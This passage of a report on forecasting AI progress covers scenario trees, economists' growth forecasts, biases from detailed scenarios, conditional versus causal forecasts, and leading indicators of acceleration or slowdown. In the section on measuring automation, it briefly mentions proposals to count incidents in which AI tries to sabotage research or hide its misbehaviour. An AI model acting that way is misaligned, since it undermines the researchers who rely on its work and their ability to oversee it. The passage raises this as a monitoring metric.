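(0.386 × 2.0%) + (0.474 × 2.6%) + (0.140 × 3.3%) = 2.5%

This matches the direct forecast. Medians don't have to average out this closely, but a large gap would have suggested that the economists had not thought the scenarios through.

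The tree also lets someone change one level and keep the next. Suppose a reader of METR's assessment of Anthropic raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and scales down the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion. With the economists' growth forecasts unchanged, expected growth rises only from 2.5% to 2.8%. A LEAP survey of February 2026 seems to show a similar pattern. Karger and colleagues report that its participants thought rapid progress was more likely than participants in their own study did, but gave much the same economic forecasts.

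The economists expected larger effects by 2050. They forecast that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work if progress was rapid, compared with 62% in early 2026. They were also much less certain, and their combined forecasts gave roughly a one in seven chance that the share would fall below 45% in this scenario. People from AI companies and policy organisations expected growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s if progress was rapid, while the economists expected 3.5%. Both groups' medians were far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

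The scenarios describe only what AI can do. Karger and colleagues told participants that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and some worried that rapid progress would cause social unrest.

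The growth figures therefore already include some resistance from society, but nobody can tell how much. To show this resistance explicitly, a forecaster could add a split between capability and growth, such as whether generative AI assists more than 20% of working hours in 2030. That split would need an estimate of how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI use, which the survey did not ask for, although it did ask how much people would use AI in each scenario.

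### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the forecasts came from the pace of AI progress and how much from its effects. For each economist, they fitted a probability distribution to the answers. They then combined the distributions and divided the total variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts. For growth in the years to 2030, the result was:

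| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Nearly all the disagreement is about what AI will do to the economy rather than how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI itself.

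Rough arithmetic shows why the last share is so small. The middle half of the economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

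The calculation probably understates disagreement about the pace of AI. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate can therefore appear to disagree about economics. The middle half of the economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, and the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points, so disagreement over slow versus moderate progress could account for about a quarter of a point. That is twice the effect of disagreement about rapid progress, but much less than the disagreement within each scenario.

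Economists may also have imagined different kinds of AI when they read the word "rapid". The written explanations suggest that participants who departed from the description usually expected faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside each question, which may have pulled the forecasts towards past values.

Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry. An economist who pictures an excellent software engineer disagrees about the AI with a researcher who pictures superintelligence. If both pick "rapid" in a survey, their disagreement would be recorded as one about growth.

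### Choosing which questions to include

Every yes-or-no event doubles the number of paths, so a tree with ten events has 1,024. Forecasters need a way to leave out events that would hardly change the forecast.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a scenario tree for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that would greatly raise this estimate and was at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030, and did the same for later dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

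They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer. The value has two parts, one for each possible answer:

value = P(yes) × *D*(yes) + P(no) × *D*(no)

*D* measures how far an answer moves the forecast. If the forecast starts at *p* and the answer moves it to *q*, then

*D* = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

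This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *D* is zero if the answer leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing a question's value by the maximum, the value of learning the final outcome itself, gives the share of the uncertainty that the question can be expected to resolve.

For an invented example, take someone who gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and is considering two questions.

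| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will every leading company begin a year-long halt by March 2027? | 2% | 0% | 51% | 2% |
| Will AI pass a particular research test by March 2027? | 50% | 70% | 30% | 12% |

The halt would settle the matter, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth much less than asking about the test. People often fill trees with dramatic events instead. The interviewers noticed this tendency too and thought their technique might have encouraged it.

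Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But no single question came close to settling the issue. For the superforecasters, the most informative question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of it happening again. Knowing the answer would resolve about 6% of their uncertainty.

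With so few forecasters, one person can determine a ranking. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question resolved 25% of the uncertainty, compared with an average of less than 4% for the group. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions in the main survey.

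The best questions also depend on who is asking. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger examined their disagreement. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend, while the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour. Similarly, someone unsure how fast AI will improve needs different questions from someone unsure whether governments will act, so a scenario tree that covers both uncertainties needs both kinds of question.

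People can use a tree to find where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who got 35% and 46% from the worked tree above might have argued about AI capabilities without it. By comparing their trees, they could see that they agree on the 50% and the 19% and differ only about when a slowdown is likely.

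### How detail inflates probabilities

People using a scenario tree have to picture specific events, which tend to seem more likely than they are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with participants in a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also have broken down without an invasion. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

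Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect in their 1994 support theory. People judge a probability by how much support for it comes to mind, and breaking an event into parts brings more to mind. In one of their studies, students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

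A forecaster can easily do the same with slowdowns. Suppose she gives a 19% chance that a deliberate slowdown of any kind will delay TED-AI by a year. If asked separately how likely each cause is to come first, she might say 8% for an agreement between companies, 9% for an American law, 5% for a treaty and 6% for anything else. These add up to 28%, even though she has learned nothing new.

Experts make this error too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for countries such as Canada and Japan. The more they broke the possibilities down, the higher the probabilities they gave, until the total for all possible futures was well over 100%. Open-minded experts who drew on many ideas were usually better forecasters than those who relied on one big theory, but they were more prone to this error.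 They could imagine more ways for each scenario to come true.

Something similar may have happened to the superforecasters in the extinction study. McCaslin and colleagues took four of the most informative questions, which have 16 possible combinations of answers, and asked seven superforecasters for the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The average risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%.

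These two changes account for about 0.5 points of the rise. Some of the rest may come from the arithmetic, because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks. The two changes may have been reasonable, since people had more than six months of AI news between the surveys. The researchers could not tell whether the news or the exercise had changed people's minds.

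A tree can also make an outcome look too unlikely. If a forecaster describes one route to TED-AI in six steps and gives each step a 70% chance, the whole route gets only 12%. She may have forgotten other routes, or failed to notice that if the first three steps succeed, the others become more likely. Forecasters tend to give an outcome a higher probability when they divide it into alternatives and a lower one when they divide it into required steps. Someone who lists eight ways to slow AI but describes fast progress as a chain of six steps will make a slowdown look too likely for both reasons.

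The simplest remedy is to ask for the total before the parts. If the parts don't add up to the total, the forecaster should look for the reason and decide which figure to change. Describing both sides of the tree in about the same detail also helps, as does including a branch for causes nobody has thought of.

Most researchers also check that the probabilities are consistent. In the 16-way exercise, McCaslin and colleagues made each person's probabilities add up to 100% and displayed the overall risk they implied. Karger and colleagues contacted participants whose answers conflicted and let them revise. The revisions made little difference to the combined forecasts. Even after these checks, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers to each question implied an impossible distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios, though the curve-fitting may have caused some of that.

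Scaling the numbers until they add up to 100% doesn't remove the bias. The forecaster gives a total of 28% to her four causes of a slowdown and 81% to no slowdown, which adds up to 109%. Dividing everything by 1.09 puts the chance of a slowdown at 26%, still well above her original 19%.

AI forecasts provide some evidence that removing contradictions doesn't always improve accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways to correct contradictory forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training for the task removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. The best method used a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without access to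 the reasoning. People, too, probably benefit more from rethinking contradictory forecasts than from just adjusting the numbers to make them consistent.

### Conditional forecasts are not causal

Policymakers often want to know what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that policymakers who are told an event has a 20% chance still know little about whether they could alter it, and recommend asking how forecasts would differ under different policies. But the difference between those forecasts may not be the effect of the policy.

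*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an American election. A forecaster might correctly say that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. That doesn't mean a Democratic victory would harm the economy. A bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue into the following year.

Slowdowns present the same problem. In the version of the worked tree where fast progress provokes a slowdown, the four paths have these probabilities:

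| | Slowdown | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fast branch | 15% | 35% |
| Slower branch | 4% | 46% |

Suppose that every slowdown delays TED-AI by exactly one year. Suppose also that on the slower branch, TED-AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 if nobody slows it down. A forecaster who wants the chance of TED-AI before 2029 can then work out two conditional forecasts:

- **If there is a slowdown:** TED-AI arrives in 2028 on the fast branch and misses the deadline on the slower one, so the chance is 15 out of 19, or 79%.
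- **If there is no slowdown:** TED-AI arrives in time on the whole of the fast branch and a fifth of the slower one, so the chance is about 44 out of 81, or 55%.

TED-AI is more likely to arrive before 2029 in scenarios with a slowdown than in those without one, even though a slowdown delays it on every path. This is because a slowdown is more likely when AI is already improving fast, and the faster progress outweighs the delay.

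To find the effect of a slowdown, the forecaster has to hold the probability of each branch fixed. If a slowdown happened on both branches, the probability of TED-AI arriving before 2029 would be 50%. If it happened on neither, the probability would be 50% plus a fifth of the other 50%, or 60%. A slowdown therefore lowers the probability by 10 percentage points. Someone who read the two conditional forecasts as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that a slowdown raises it by 24 points.

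McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. This makes no difference for prediction, because a warning sign can be as informative as a cause. But a government would not reduce the danger by suppressing a warning sign that doesn't cause it.

From their survey of economists, Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. They base this on the gap between two forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force, 59.2% if progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. They warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect. For example, a strong economy might both fund faster AI progress and keep more people in work, in which case the gap would understate the number of jobs lost to AI.

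A forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by adding the common causes to the tree and comparing branches that differ only in the decision. In the election example, that means comparing a Democratic and a Republican victory given the same economy beforehand. The method fails if she overlooks an important common cause. It can also fail if she holds fixed something that the decision changes. For instance, comparing futures with the same growth in computing power would hide much of the effect of a law that limits computing power.

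### Can AI fill in the branches?

Alexander notes that nobody would ask people to forecast every combination of ten variables, but having an AI forecaster do it would only cost somewhat more. AI is now good enough at ordinary questions to make this attractive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

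Alexander reports that in late 2025 the institute found AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if it had not fully understood the idea. The researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, and expected it to improve gradually. They were preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

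Contradictions are another weakness, and they can occur in many places in a large tree. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures them by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If an AI gives TED-AI a 45% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 62% chance of not doing so, a gambler can sell it two bets that each pay $1, one on each outcome, for a total of $1.07. Only one bet will pay out, so the gambler keeps seven cents.

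A test of language models on events based on share prices found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details could make the incoherence about ten times worse, so AI forecasters, like people, are sensitive to how much detail a question contains. The test doesn't require knowing any outcomes, so researchers could use it today on a scenario tree that ends in 2050.

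Better methods can remove most of these contradictions. The trained model in Yuan and colleagues' study reduced three kinds by between 82% and 90%. One kind occurs when the probabilities of several outcomes don't add up to 100%, even though exactly one of them must happen. The method should therefore help with the complete paths through a tree, since exactly one path must happen. But it doesn't directly check conditional probabilities, and it was too expensive and slow for the researchers to use on large numbers of related forecasts. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes a simpler approach in which the company's system forecasts both branches of a condition together so that they stay consistent.

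Causal forecasts are the hardest to test, because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each outcome occurs and what the decision caused. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also benchmarks forecasting in simulated worlds.

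Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to predict than a game, the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in both. That may be too hopeful for AI policy. Everything that could affect a game's result is on record, but most forecasters can't see some of the factors that cause both fast AI progress and a slowdown, such as what companies see in their unreleased models.

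## Which leading indicators tell the branches apart?

Most forecasters can't look inside an AI company, so they have to judge from public evidence which branch the world is on. Useful evidence is scarcer than it seems. A record-breaking model, for example, is almost certain to appear whether AI progress is fast or slow.

### What makes an indicator useful

The strength of an indicator depends on how much likelier a reading is on one branch than on another. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If a reading has a 60% chance on the fast branch and a 20% chance on the slower one, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

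new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast branch one chance in three, or odds of 1 to 2. If the reading appears, her odds rise to 3 to 2, or a 60% chance.

If the reading doesn't appear, she should lower her probability of the fast branch. The reading would be absent 40% of the time on the fast branch and 80% of the time on the slower one, so the odds of the fast branch fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the probabilities she would hold after the two results average to the one in three she started with, so a forecaster who expects to become more confident in the fast branch whatever the result has made a mistake.

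Suppose she finds a second indicator that is just as strong. If it is related to the first only through the branch, high readings on both raise the odds of the fast branch to 9 to 2, a probability of 82%. But if both come from the same test scores, the second will nearly always be high when the first is, say 95% of the time on the fast branch and 90% on the slower one. The second reading then has a ratio of only 1.06 and raises the probability from 60% to 61%.

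Forecasters can easily miss that two indicators rest on the same data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared two readings for Anthropic's Mythos model. It was roughly on trend on Epoch's ECI scale, but Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both readings came from Anthropic's scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale. Forecasters also estimate time horizons from ECI scores when METR hasn't tested a model, and those estimates add no evidence beyond the ECI scores.

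A strong indicator doesn't help if it arrives too late. Tests can stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, and companies can train for the tests that people watch. Companies can also withhold results, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A reading that rarely occurs is seldom worth waiting for, so an indicator's value of information also depends on how likely each reading is.

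### Signs of acceleration

The tasks behind METR's original time horizon chart are now too easy for the best models. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The estimates were already very uncertain in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about two years.

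As METR ran out of tasks hard enough to test new models, its results depended more on its choices about analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

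Even a reliable growth rate can mislead, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of fast growth may only mean that models are passing through a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

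METR released a new version of its chart in November. As part of that release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so these tests of judgement are far from saturated. The first AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff want to use would probably be better evidence for the fast branch than another coding record.

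Data from inside AI companies suggests that models are less capable than the benchmarks indicate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with results on real research tasks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

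METR had already warned that its tasks are much tidier than real work, so some gap was likely. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of them were, even a perfect AI could not reach 80%. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is evidence for the slower branch, and it counts for more because it doesn't come from the usual benchmarks.

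The ECI saturates less easily. The leading models scored about 161 in August 2026, and in November Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gain of about 13 points in three months, compared with about four at the earlier rate of 15 points a year. But one model is weak evidence of a new trend. Todd thought Mythos might have been a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

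A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Coding uplift is closer to the research feedback loop than any benchmark, but METR's study and Anthropic's staff survey gave very different estimates of it. The growth in staff-reported uplift may be more trustworthy than its level. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that the figure from Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff always exaggerate the gain by a factor of three, the true gain still grew twelvefold, from 0.08 to 1. This reasoning fails if staff exaggerated more as the models improved.

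Some companies also publish the share of research tasks that AI completes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

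These shares depend on which tasks people give to AI. If researchers give it harder tasks as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often, which is better evidence of rising ability than a higher success rate alone. A fixed set of tasks would make comparisons easier until models solved them all.

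Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could have risen even if no company's own growth rate did, because faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

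Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 144% in the second. Over a full year, the third-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 and the second-quarter rate by 35. Todd had warned that there wasn't enough computing power to sustain the earlier pace, so the slowdown may reflect the supply of chips more than how useful AI is.

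The price of computing power is even harder to interpret. It normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in four months. The price could rise because AI workers have become more valuable, which would favour the fast branch, or because chips are scarce, which would slow progress. To tell these causes apart, a forecaster needs to know how many new chips came onto the market.

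### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

It is hard to tell from a chart whether a noisy trend has bent upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for this more formally, using four metrics: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

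Epoch then compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and a second line for all other models.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on later results:

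1. Fit the curve to early data, such as ECI scores up to June 2024.
2. Predict the scores of models from the next six months and measure the errors, giving extra weight to large ones.
3. Add the next observation to the early data and repeat.
4. Find the curve with the smallest average error, then leave out different parts of the data to see whether another curve would win.

On three of the four metrics, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023. The two-line curve fit the data best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held when Epoch prepared the data in several ways, partly to check that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster.

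WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of data on this metric from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The three positive results are not independent evidence, because all of them come mainly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have known to give reasoning models a separate line.

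The test does little to separate the fast branch from the slower one, because forecasters who favor either branch would have expected the result. A single speed-up in 2024 followed by steady progress fits the data well, and so do several curves in which progress keeps accelerating. A further bend in the trend among reasoning models would be much more informative, especially if it also appeared outside coding and mathematics.

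### Measuring automation inside companies

A feedback loop depends on what AI actually does for researchers, whereas benchmarks measure only what it could do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking its actual use and effects, drawn from experiments, staff surveys and company records. Each metric has weaknesses, so they recommend using several together. The table lists six of them, with an alternative explanation for each reading.

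| Metric | Reading that suggests automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power as a share of research spending | It rises | Chips become more expensive |
| Number of human researchers | It falls | The company runs short of money |
| Computing power spent on running AI internally | It rises | Staff use AI wastefully |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | AI makes more mistakes |
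| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list gets longer | The company becomes less careful |
| Computing power needed for a given test score | It falls faster than before | Developers train for that test |

Outsiders could estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources. Most of the other figures would have to come from the companies, which may regard them as commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them confidentially to governments, perhaps to be published as industry-wide totals. Totals would not show which company was ahead, but forecasters could still see whether automation was rising.

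Some of the metrics could also give early warning of a slowdown. Chan and colleagues would be concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while defects in its work increased. They also propose counting incidents in which AI tries to sabotage research or hide its misbehaviour. More such incidents would make a serious accident more likely, and therefore government intervention more likely too.

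### Signs of a deliberate slowdown

Signs of a deliberate slowdown range from opinions to enforced rules. Opinions can give years of notice but are weak evidence, while a company cancelling a training run is strong evidence that comes with almost no notice.

For example, the Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowdowns will delay TED-AI by at least a year. If the leading companies issued a new joint promise to slow down, and such a promise were twice as likely when a long delay is coming as when it isn't, the chance would rise to 32%. If they instead canceled their largest training runs, and that were 30 times as likely when a long delay is coming, the chance would rise to 88%. Both ratios are invented, but actions are probably much stronger evidence than promises. A forecaster who starts from the 19% shouldn't adjust it for the promises of September 2026, because the panel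 already knew about them when it answered in December.

Opinion polls are among the weakest signs. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Development then accelerated. Many people have opinions about AI that don't affect their vote, so it would help more to know how much they care. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. A sharp rise in the share who answer "AI" would be a stronger sign than another poll in which most people say they are worried.

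Rising public concern may be evidence both for the fast branch and for a slowdown, since fast progress can provoke opposition. A forecaster has to decide which split in the scenario tree she is updating, and should not count the same poll as independent evidence for both.

Election results matter more because they change who can act. But voters choose candidates for many reasons, so a victory for someone who criticised AI companies may have little to do with AI. A local referendum on a data centre measures opinion on that question more directly. Federal action depends heavily on the president, and the winner of the next presidential election, in November 2028, takes office in January 2029. If TED-AI would otherwise arrive before 2028, the sitting president's statements and orders are better indicators than any election.

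Most bills in Congress never become law, so a newly introduced bill is weak evidence of a slowdown, even if it would let the government block dangerous models. A bill that has passed a legislature is much stronger evidence, but it can still be vetoed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the most expensive models.

The powers in a bill and the date they begin also determine which forecasts it should change. A power to block releases mainly affects forecasts of deployment, while a power to limit how fast capabilities grow affects the date of TED-AI. A bill signed in July 2027 whose powers began a year later would come too late to affect any model due in 2027, unless companies slowed down in anticipation.

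Governments can sometimes act against AI models without a new law, so forecasters who watched only Congress would have had no warning of the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Disputes over data centres give earlier warning, since a large site can take years to build. For the same reason, a permit refused in December 2026 has little effect on whether TED-AI arrives in 2027. Developers may also build elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

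The amount of capacity that comes into operation is a better measure than the number of disputes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, surveyed in late 2025. It says the world had 36 gigawatts of very large data centres in 2024, and the median expert expected 92 by the end of 2030. That is growth of about 17% a year, which would bring the total to about 49 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 58 by the end of 2027. If the total fell well short of this while local opposition grew, opposition might be slowing construction. Forecasters would first have to rule out shortages of electricity or money, and not all of these sites are for AI.

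Statements from AI companies and researchers have a poor record as signs of a slowdown. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei's essay in September 2026. On 9 November, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced lower prices and faster output. The release doesn't contradict the essay, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown.

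A company's statement is stronger evidence if being wrong would hurt the company. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, capabilities must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Investors can sue over misleading filings, which makes the warning more credible than a blog post, but companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

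Companies' public targets are another indicator. OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it postponed that date for safety reasons, and competitors made similar changes, a deliberate slowdown would look much more likely. A postponement without a stated reason could just as easily mean that the research was going badly.

### Signs of use

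Adoption and employment are poor early signs of how fast AI is improving, although they are what many people most want to forecast. A company has to choose a system, connect it to its own data and work out who is responsible for mistakes. It might hire fewer people only after that, and official statistics take even longer to appear.

AI use can also be widespread on both branches. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools every day, and a report from Google's parent company that AI generated half of its new code. Neither figure helps much to predict when AI will do the whole job. AI use is a better indicator of resistance. If models keep improving but hospitals, banks and schools stop adopting them, distrust or legal liability may be slowing deployment even though capability is on the fast branch.

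Changes in employment are also hard to attribute to AI because they have many possible causes. FRI reports that people with no more than a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panelists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040, so another year at that level would be unsurprising on either branch.

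A rarer event would be a more useful indicator. In the same survey, experts forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and only 5% by the end of 2027. If it happened in 2027, it would be much easier to explain on the fast branch, although a stock market bubble could also produce such high valuations.

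The table compares the main indicators. The lead times are rough judgements about how long before the outcome a useful reading might appear.

| Indicator | Branch favoured by a high reading | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Fast progress | Months to years | Very uncertain for the best models |
| ECI | Fast progress, if growth speeds up | Months to years | Doesn't guarantee ability at real work |
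| Coding uplift | Fast progress | Months to years | Staff may exaggerate |
| Share of research tasks automated | Fast progress | Months | Companies choose the tasks and what to publish |
| Revenue | Fast progress | Months | Depends on the supply of chips |
| Opinion polls | Slowdown | Years | Concern often leads to no action |
| Election results | Slowdown | One year or more | Voters care about many other issues |
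| Bills | Slowdown | Months to years | Most fail, and some affect only releases |
| Data-centre disputes | Slowdown | Years | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Binding action by companies or governments | Slowdown | Little or none | Arrives late |
| Adoption and employment | Fast progress, but weakly | None, since they lag | Many other causes |

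## How should a forecast change from month to month, and how do forecasters change theirs?

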